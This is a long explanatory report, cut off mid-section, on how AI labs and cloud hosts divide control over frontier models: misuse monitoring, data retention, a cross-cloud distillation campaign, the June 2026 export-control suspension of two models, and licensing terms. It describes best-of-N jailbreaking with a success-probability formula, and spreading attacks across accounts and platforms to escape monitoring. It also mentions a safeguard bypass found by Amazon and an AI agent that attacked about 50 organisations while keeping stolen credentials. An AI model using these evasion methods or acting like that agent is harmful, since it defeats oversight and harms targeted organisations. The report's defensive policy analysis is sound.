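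Microsoft cut off only particular services to one unit and continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Israel's military also had other suppliers, which Microsoft's decision did not bind. The Associated Press found that Google and Amazon were providing the military with cloud and AI services under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021.

Microsoft also acted only after journalists had published their findings about what the customer was doing, even though it had a clear rule and the power to enforce it. Its earlier review had found no evidence of harm. In the later review, it relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's content.

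## Who can read the traffic and detect misuse?

Microsoft could act against the Israeli unit without reading the unit's content because Microsoft's own business records held enough evidence. Most misuse leaves no such evidence in business records. A customer who uses a model to plan a fraud gets the same kind of bill as everyone else, so a lab that cannot see the prompts and answers depends on someone else to discover the fraud.

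When a cloud host runs the model, the host usually reviews the traffic for misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to obtain this traffic for its most capable models. Customers objected, and by the autumn AWS was reviewing Bedrock traffic itself and passing none of it to Anthropic.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

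P(at least one of N attempts succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a safeguard stops 99.5% of attempts, someone who makes 500 attempts has about a 92% chance of getting past it at least once. This assumes the attempts are independent, which variations of one prompt are not, so the true figure would differ. Anyone who saw all 500 attempts together would easily notice the attack.

Stolen passwords and keys cause a similar problem. A thief who has a company's API key can send requests that each look ordinary, and only a change in the account's behaviour over time reveals the theft. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, handing tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials from one session to the next.

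Zero data retention makes this kind of detection impossible, because the service deletes each prompt and answer before anyone can compare it with the next. Even if the service keeps them, whoever examines the records needs to see enough of the activity to recognize misuse. A customer can see its own accounts, AWS can see those on Bedrock, and Anthropic can see those on the services it runs. If an attacker divides the work among several platforms, each company can see only part of it.

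### The older bargain on Bedrock

Before Fable 5, prompts to Claude on Bedrock and Claude's answers stayed with Amazon, and Anthropic never saw them. InfoQ's June 2026 report *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* credits this guarantee with getting Bedrock through customers' legal and security reviews. The guarantee still holds for the older models. As of 23 November, AWS retained nothing that customers sent to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever retention setting they chose.

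Anthropic therefore relied on AWS to police these customers. AWS may use automated tools to look for breaches of a lab's rules as well as its own. If the tools find something, AWS may email the customer about it and may suspend them if they do not reply. Anthropic's contract also lets it question Bedrock customers directly, but only if it already has some reason to suspect them. Anthropic never received their traffic, so it could not look there for a reason.

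### A copying campaign across several clouds

In February 2026 Anthropic described a campaign that exploited this division. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges between them and Claude, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

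Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. The resellers spread the traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party clouds, and mixed it with requests from unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

A typical prompt used to copy Claude might ask it to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, but many honest customers also make such requests. Anthropic recognised the copying when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also found accounts with the same payment methods and closely matched timing. Moonshot used a variety of accounts and access routes, which made it harder to see that one company was behind them.

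On Bedrock, AWS held the prompts and payment details, so Anthropic would have lacked its best clues there. Other companies helped Anthropic, and some of them had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also began sharing technical indicators of the campaigns with cloud providers. A lab that could see all of its own model's traffic would have needed less help from other companies.

The cloud routes did not prevent all detection. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its copying campaign was still running, and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has not published how much of the copying went through clouds, so it is unknown how much they hindered detection. The accusations come from Anthropic and are against its competitors, but the clouds would make detection harder whoever was behind the accounts.

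### The 30-day rule

Anthropic was already reconsidering how long it kept data. On 29 March 2026, its staff sent leadership a report on how changes to data retention could improve the company's safeguards. The new policy took effect on 9 June, the day Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

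The policy applies to what Anthropic calls Covered Models, which are substantially more capable than earlier generations and would be more dangerous if misused. As of 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. By default, prompts and answers for these models must be kept for at least 30 days on every platform. Existing arrangements still apply to other Claude models, including Opus 5.5.

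When Anthropic holds the data itself, its employees cannot read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, for example when an automated system has flagged them. Each access leaves an entry in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

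The new policy changed the earlier arrangement on Bedrock. To use Fable 5, a customer had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which allowed AWS to send prompts and answers to Anthropic. AWS warned in its launch post that once a customer opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". This first version lasted three days, until a US export-control directive led Anthropic to have both models suspended.

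### What customers objected to

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that the main reason to use Bedrock was its position as the "neutral place between companies and model providers", and that AWS had given this up. Without it, he wrote, Bedrock amounted to Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

The change also created legal work. Anthropic became a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data on behalf of the customer's supplier. A regulated customer would have to list Anthropic in its records, amend contracts and reconsider its legal grounds for each use of the model. A German user called the change a "deal breaker". A user with health data pointed out on Reddit that US law requires a specific contract before a supplier handles patients' records, which the user had with AWS but not with Anthropic.

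Farris also worried that US authorities could demand the stored data from Anthropic. This objection is weaker, because AWS is also an American company and already faced the same kind of demand. But there was nothing to hand over under zero retention, and the 30-day rule created records that authorities could demand from whichever company kept them.

AWS made matters worse by releasing the new setting in the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. An administrator could block the setting across a whole organisation, but AWS had put the instructions in an unannounced part of its documentation. AWS also logged changes to the setting separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's monitoring software could miss an employee agreeing to share the company's data.

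Anthropic's own account is stronger evidence of wider opposition than a few Reddit comments and one researcher's critique. The company later acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. They generally accepted the security argument but, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, objected to having Anthropic as the reviewer.

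### AWS becomes the reviewer

By November AWS was storing Fable traffic and reviewing it itself. AWS's documentation of 23 November describes a setting, "aws_review", that lets customers allow this for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Accounts set to zero retention cannot use these models on Bedrock.

The companies have not published the date of the change, but it probably came between mid-June and late July. On 16 June, AWS still described sharing data with labs. Anthropic told customers in the 26 July version of its retention policy that data retained on Bedrock stayed in AWS, although it could have been describing a plan that AWS had yet to carry out.

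AWS's two November documents also differ on what its staff may read. The 4 November document limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. In the 23 November document, AWS wrote that it may review data "on any request". The difference could be loose drafting, but a law firm with privileged documents would want to know which version applies.

AWS says it conducts human review because some labs make it a condition of access to their models. Anthropic therefore still sets the requirement for review, and AWS carries it out. AWS also consults the lab when a customer asks for zero retention on a model that normally requires storage.

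AWS has an advantage as a reviewer because it can compare suspicious prompts with the customer's billing and login history, which Anthropic cannot see. But AWS employees must now judge possible breaches of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic cannot read the transcripts to check their judgement or look for new kinds of attack. AWS's documentation rules out sharing a customer's content, but does not address whether AWS tells Anthropic which customers it caught or what they did.

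### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced another solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets eligible organisations keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic developed it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers, including eight members of a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives 23 November as the public beta's opening date.

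With all of its options turned on, EFS works roughly as follows:

1. The customer sets up storage with Amazon or Google and controls the encryption keys, access rules and access log. The customer also pays for the storage.
2. The service answers each request as usual and transfers the prompt and answer to this storage. Anthropic and the cloud host keep no copy afterwards.
3. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond their users' intentions.
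4. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case. It contains no prompts or answers, and the customer can feed it into its existing security software.
5. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

Employees of Anthropic and the cloud host cannot read the conversations. For Claude on Bedrock and the Google-managed version, Pogorelec reports that the cloud host operates the automated systems that detect misuse and that the data never leaves the host's environment. A security chief at Wells Fargo praised EFS in September because the bank would keep its data "while Anthropic operates the detection", but on Bedrock AWS operates it.

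EFS works well when the customer is a victim. A bank wants to know if its key has been stolen, and its staff can investigate faster than Anthropic could. EFS works less well if the customer's management ordered the misuse, because the alert goes to the people responsible for it. Anthropic's usage policy and the classifiers that block individual requests still apply, and the eligibility check should exclude some bad customers in advance. But Anthropic will depend on the customer's report to learn what the flagged conversations contained.

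EFS would also have done little against the copying campaign in February, because each customer's storage holds only that customer's traffic and the campaign used thousands of accounts that looked unrelated. Fraudulent accounts would probably not qualify for EFS, so their Fable traffic would fall under the ordinary 30-day rule. AWS could then search for patterns across Bedrock, Google across its platform and Anthropic across its own services. The three companies would still have to share what they found to see the whole campaign.

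Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window. Help Net Security pointed out that the length matters to anyone estimating what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. It also noted that Anthropic argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without showing that the period had to be 30 days.

While customers waited for EFS, Anthropic let eligible ones use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. On Bedrock this exemption ends on 31 December 2026, just over five weeks after the beta opened. For several months, some of Anthropic's largest customers could therefore use its most capable public models without the cross-request monitoring that Anthropic had called necessary. Anthropic presumably judged that well-known banks and hospitals posed less risk than customers it didn't know, or that losing their business would cost too much. Foundry customers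 may wait longer for EFS, which did not yet support that platform in late November.

OpenAI announced a competing plan on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that also searches for patterns across requests without letting the lab's employees read them. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can send OpenAI the relevant conversations as part of an appeal.

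That signal warns OpenAI automatically, so a customer who ignored an alert could not hide it from the lab. Anthropic's descriptions of EFS do not mention a warning of this kind. However, OpenAI's announcement concerns customers of its own API and does not mention Azure or Bedrock, where OpenAI lacks even this limited view.

### Google's two levels of monitoring

Google monitors most models lightly. It uses classifiers to detect suspicious activity, and if they flag any, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. Customers can apply for an exemption from this logging, and those with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default, so Google probably scrutinizes its largest customers least.

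Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum, which customers must accept before using Fable or Mythos, is much stricter. As of 25 August, Google Cloud logged every prompt and answer for these models and kept the logs for up to 30 days. It ran automated tools over the logs, and authorised employees could read what the tools flagged. Google stored the logs in the region the customer had chosen, but did not encrypt them with the customer's own keys.

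At the time, Google required these customers to share the data with Anthropic. This seems to conflict with the July policy in which Anthropic told customers that retained data "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform). Anthropic's reviewers might have examined the data on Google's machines, or one of the two documents might have been out of date. Google's document is later and more specific, so it is the better guide to the rules in August.

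By November, EFS customers of the Google-managed service had an alternative. Their data stays in Google's environment, and neither Google's nor Anthropic's employees can read it. In October, Google still had a way to send data to Anthropic, because security professionals who wanted looser safeguards had to agree to share their data. It is unclear whether ordinary Fable customers on Vertex AI must still agree to this.

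### OpenAI's models on Azure and Bedrock

OpenAI sees none of the traffic on Azure, so Microsoft's abuse monitoring has to find the misuse. According to Microsoft, the system scores a customer's behaviour by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer seems to intend it. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score.

Another AI model then usually examines a sample of the suspicious traffic, without storing it. Microsoft added this step to its documentation in November 2024. Microsoft employees review the traffic if the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable. They can open only material that the system has flagged or connected to a suspicious pattern, and a manager must approve their access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees work there.

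If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer and normally gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. It can suspend customers who don't, and may skip the warning in severe cases.

Microsoft can approve a customer to have the storage and human review turned off, but automated checks may continue. If Müller's firm got this approval for its psychiatric notes, no Microsoft employee would read them. If the automated checks then found signs of serious abuse, Microsoft could restrict the firm's access, or ask it to accept human review again to reduce the risk of suspension. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

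Amazon stores less of the traffic to OpenAI's models than of the traffic to Fable. As of 4 November, AWS kept only traffic that a classifier had flagged, for up to 30 days, and checked it for abuse with automated tools. OpenAI received none of this traffic, and eligible customers could ask for zero retention. These terms apply to the GPT models but not to the open-weight gpt-oss models.

Keeping only flagged traffic intrudes less on customers, but an attacker can divide a job into requests that each look harmless, which is the gap Anthropic was trying to close. The classifier may flag none of those requests, and AWS will then have nothing to compare later. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are close in general ability, so the difference in treatment probably reflects what each lab asked of Amazon more than any difference in risk.

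| Model and platform | What the operator stores by default | Whose employees may read it | Does the lab receive it? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | No | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable on Vertex AI, Google managed | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google; Anthropic's access not described | Yes, for Fable 5 | August 2026 |
| Claude Fable in Microsoft Foundry | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Yes, because Anthropic runs the service | November 2026 |
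| OpenAI's models on Azure | Traffic held for human review | Microsoft | No | May 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | No human review described | No | November 2026 |

### Microsoft's case against a reselling network

A host can pursue people who abuse a lab's models, as Microsoft did in December 2024 when it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of belonging to a network, which it calls Storm-2139, that broke into customers' accounts with AI services, including Azure OpenAI. TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit* reports that Microsoft announced the case on 10 January 2025.

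The network had collected login credentials that customers had accidentally made public. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built tools to get around the services' safeguards, and others sold access to the tools, often at several price levels. Buyers used the tools to make nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

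The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. When the filings became public in January, members blamed one another, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Some also posted the lawyers' personal details online. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in the United States and abroad.

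Microsoft brought the case under its own acceptable use policy and code of conduct, as well as US law. Its announcement does not mention any part played by OpenAI. OpenAI would have found it difficult to bring such a case because the stolen accounts belonged to Microsoft's customers, the network had broken those customers' contracts with Microsoft, and Microsoft held the account records and the traffic.

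The announcement leaves out how Microsoft first noticed the thefts and how long the network had been operating, so it is poor evidence of how quickly Azure's monitoring detects misuse. Each victim could have cancelled its own stolen key, but the network would have switched to another customer's. Because Microsoft could see activity across many customers, it could connect the thefts and go after the people selling the access.

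## Who can withdraw a model from the clouds?

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models became unavailable to every customer on every cloud, three days after their release. A report by Amazon's researchers had alarmed the US government, which sent Anthropic an order. Anthropic then switched off the models on its own service and asked Amazon to revoke access on Bedrock.

### From Amazon's test to the White House

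Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon began selling Fable 5 that day. Its researchers soon tested the model and found a way past some of the safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Kahn (2026), also writing for Fortune, wrote that it was unclear why Amazon had run the tests and when it first contacted Anthropic.

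On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the flaw and that the officials suggested taking it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that the hacking abilities of other labs' models were also a concern.

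Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* makes Amazon's approach look more deliberate. It says Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and people close to Amazon had a reason to make the conversation sound incidental. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

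Some officials were already uneasy. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had also given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than the administration had approved. Amazon's call may therefore have affected the timing of the order more than the decision to issue one. However, a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

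### The order of 12 June

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, then gave it 90 minutes to act. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials demanded it take both models down and gave no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan write that Anthropic could instead have fixed the flaw. Anthropic did neither in time, and the Commerce Department sent a letter.

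The letter required Anthropic, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

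Two outage-tracking websites kept copies of the companies' notices from that evening, in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The times below come from those copies and from Anthropic and Axios.

| US Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes, according to an Anthropic source |
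| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

AWS's notice applied to "all users in all regions" and left every other Claude model running. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also removed Fable 5 from its programming assistant, Copilot, that day. GitHub (2026) told customers it was following Anthropic's announcement. The notices don't show exactly when each machine stopped responding, but the whole process ended less than five hours after the letter arrived.

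### The return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The government made its first concession on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report and accepted conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

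In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to make the model available on its own platforms from 1 July and on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". For some customers, the wait on Bedrock was very short. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a developer at a Japanese company that resells Claude got an answer from the model at 15:50 Japan time on 1 July, which was 23:50 on 30 June in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

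But Bedrock recovered only partly. The developer reached the model through AWS's US routing, but requests through the global routing failed. Requests to the bedrock-mantle address, which AWS had advertised for Fable 5 at launch, returned a message that the model did not exist.

Fable 5 also returned to Copilot on 1 July, according to a GitHub post that traeai (2026) reproduced. The dates for Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry are less certain. When Google Cloud announced Claude Sonnet 5 to developers, which reached its platform on 30 June, it said Fable 5 would be "returning soon". Google Cloud's release notes record Fable 5's arrival on 9 June but not its suspension or return. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says only that customers of all three clouds regained access soon after 1 July.

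The return also gives a rough idea of how fast a new safeguard can reach a host's machines. Anthropic trained the classifier after 12 June, and Bedrock was serving Fable 5 again by 1 July. If Bedrock had the new classifier when it resumed service, AWS installed it within 19 days of the order. Classmethod lists the classifier as present, but took this from Anthropic's announcement and did not test it. The installation itself would have taken less than 19 days, because much of that time went on training the classifier and negotiating with the government.

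### How serious was the flaw?

Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access. Windows Report, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the administration waited for security experts to check Amazon's claims before it acted.

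Anthropic answered that the model had found only minor vulnerabilities, which were already known. When it gave other models the same task, several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could do this, even the small Haiku 4.5.

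Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them hurt defenders while Chinese models improved. Kahn's report on the letter doesn't indicate that most signatories had seen Amazon's findings.

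On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular flaw. It named the models that matched Fable 5, so others could check the claim, while the officials gave no comparable detail. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, so if that account is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when it issued the order.

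But the officials were also worried about how Anthropic would respond to the next flaw. Anthropic had warned that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, then for most of a day refused to pause a model built on them. An official who had believed the warning could reasonably find this alarming, even if the flaw was minor.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the flaw would only make the model weaker for defenders. Anthropic says the repair, a new classifier, stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

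Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its proposal would score each flaw on four questions: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably higher on the third, because Moussouris found the technique simple. If the companies adopt the scale, the hosts will have helped decide when a flaw in a lab's model is an emergency.

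### One request, one report and one letter

Anthropic could not remove the models from Bedrock itself because it has no access to the machines, but AWS removed them when Anthropic asked. On Foundry, Anthropic runs Fable 5 on its own infrastructure, so it did not need to ask Microsoft.

This request was easy for AWS to grant because it had little reason to keep selling a model that the US government had just restricted, and doing so might have broken the export rules. A harder test would be a lab trying to withdraw a profitable model for its own safety reasons, with no government order and with the host's customers complaining. Anthropic's control over its models on Bedrock would then depend on its contract with Amazon. OpenAI's control over its models on Azure would likewise depend on its contract with Microsoft, which runs the models and sells them under its own terms.

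In June, Amazon could presumably have stopped offering Fable 5 on Bedrock, but customers could then have bought the model from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. By taking its finding to the government instead, Amazon helped to remove the model from all three. A host therefore has some power over a lab's model even on platforms it does not run, if officials listen to it.

It is unclear whether Jassy wanted or expected that result. Amazon had money to lose from the ban, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and lost Fable 5 from its own catalogue for more than two weeks. It also tested the safeguards of a powerful model it had just begun to sell and reported a failure to the lab, as one would hope a host would. But Anthropic had very little time to answer the report before the dispute moved to the White House.

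The government sent its letter to Anthropic, not to the cloud companies. Ordering AWS alone to stop would have left the model available elsewhere. Anthropic was the only company involved in every route to Fable 5, so one letter was enough to remove it from all of them. The letter restricted only foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

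This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Fortune. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for models people use over the internet. Anthropic still complied within hours. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

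Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. As with Fable 5, the government dealt with the lab. Bedrock customers could not get GPT-5.6 until 13 July.

### Ordinary retirement

The host withdraws most models on a date it announces weeks or months ahead. Microsoft sets the dates for OpenAI's models on Azure, AWS for models on Bedrock, and Google for the models it runs on Vertex AI. Claude in Foundry follows Anthropic's schedule instead.

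Google's release notes show that the notice it gives before shutting down a model varies. On 8 July 2026, Google announced that it would shut down xAI's Grok 4.1 models on 20 August, about six weeks later, after which requests for them would return an error. On 21 July, it gave three months' notice for 16 models with public weights, including DeepSeek, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Customers of the public-weight models had less need for the longer notice because they could run the same weights elsewhere. Grok customers could keep using their version only if xAI or another host still offered it. Google suggested moving to a newer Grok model or choosing another model from its catalogue. The notice gives no reason for the shutdown, so xAI may have requested it.

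Even with a new model, a customer can plan only a few months ahead. Google Cloud lists Claude Sonnet 5 for retirement no sooner than 24 December 2026, less than six months after the model's release. Google may well keep it longer but has not promised to. A hospital that spends four months testing Sonnet 5 before using it could have to start testing a replacement soon afterwards.

A company can also remove a model from its product while the model stays on sale in the cloud. On 31 July 2026, GitHub gave Copilot users a month's notice that it would remove Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though individual subscribers on annual plans kept Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were still on sale in Microsoft Foundry in late November, so a programmer who lost either model in Copilot, which is also a Microsoft product, could buy it there.

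Separate retirement schedules are mostly a nuisance for customers, but they also limit the lab's control. If Anthropic retires an old version because a newer one is harder to jailbreak, the old version can remain on Bedrock or Vertex AI until the host's retirement date. Anthropic could ask the host to bring that date forward, as it asked AWS to revoke Fable 5, but the host would have to break its promise to customers who had planned around the later date.

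### Who gets Mythos

A lab can also withhold a model from most customers from the start. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. It began with 12 partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, and added some 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many overseas, which the administration approved. The extra 50 or so organisations that troubled officials came after those 111.

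Access to Mythos 5 on the clouds was similarly limited. In its June announcement, AWS offered the model only to the small group of customers who already had Mythos Preview. Microsoft said Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to "a small set of select users", including Glasswing participants. A large Azure or AWS customer could not get access just by asking for it.

The host still has to enforce the lab's list of approved customers, because it checks the caller on each request. Hosts also limit access to models that anyone may buy. When Fable 5 launched, AWS opened it to accounts gradually, based partly on how much they already used Bedrock. To use Mythos, a customer must be on the lab's list and have an account that the host has enabled.

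Since June the government has also had a say in who is on that list. It approved the US organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and when the controls ended four days later, Anthropic said it was still working with officials to restore access for its other partners in the United States and abroad. Before the June order, the government had also asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly did so.

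### Isolated government clouds

Asking the host may not be enough to withdraw a model from a cloud built for classified work, with no connection to the public internet. (AWS GovCloud, where AWS began selling Fable 5.1 on 1 September, is separate from Amazon's commercial regions but not isolated in this way.) Anthropic and the US government disputed in court in 2026 what a lab can still do to such a model, after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and it challenged the label. The government argued in its filings that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not alter or switch off a model already installed. It needed to say this to rebut the label, but its answer is consistent with AWS's account of Bedrock, where the lab cannot reach the machines even in an ordinary commercial region. Anthropic could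 refuse to supply the next version, or end the contract and ask the host to delete the current one. If the military wanted to keep the model, the host would have to choose between the lab and a government customer.

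## What gives the lab or the cloud company the stronger hand?

OpenAI licensed its technology to Microsoft, so Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure under Microsoft's own rules. Anthropic has not announced a comparable licence to any cloud company. It sells Claude itself on Azure and Bedrock, and its usage terms also apply on Vertex AI. This difference in contracts explains most of the difference in control. Investment, chips and the number of clouds that sell a model matter mainly because they affect what each side can demand in negotiations.

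### OpenAI's licence to Microsoft

OpenAI needed far more computing power in 2019 than it could pay for. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, and the exclusive partnership that followed lasted until 2026, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft also received a licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI.

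The licence covered much more than reselling. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the rights to continue the work even if OpenAI disappeared.

Microsoft and OpenAI have since rewritten the agreement twice. The October 2025 version accompanied OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation, and Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* summarises it. Microsoft (2026) announced the current version on 27 April.

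| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | OpenAI's technology, except AGI | Models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, with safety guardrails | Models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Clouds that may sell OpenAI's main models | Azure | Azure, until AGI | Any cloud, but new products normally reach Azure first |
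| Microsoft's stake | A right to a share of profits | 27% | 27% |
| Payments | Each company shares some revenue with the other | OpenAI also commits to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030, and Microsoft pays OpenAI none |

This licence gives Microsoft its powers over the models on Azure, and it lasts through 2032. The contract is private and may limit some of those powers. But the April announcement does not mention filters, usage policies or any right for OpenAI to recall a model, so an outsider has no reason to assume that OpenAI has that right.

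OpenAI must launch its products on Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. Read literally, this lets OpenAI launch elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. Techzine's *OpenAI ends exclusive partnership with Microsoft, AWS welcomes models* took it to mean unable or unwilling, which would give OpenAI more freedom and is probably what the companies intended.

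Now that Microsoft's payments have ended, OpenAI appears to earn no share of the sale when a customer buys GPT-6 Astra from Azure, so it has a reason to prefer customers to buy from OpenAI itself or through another cloud. But it can't threaten to take its models off Azure to get a say over Microsoft's filter, unless the private contract allows that.

### The GPT-4 test in India

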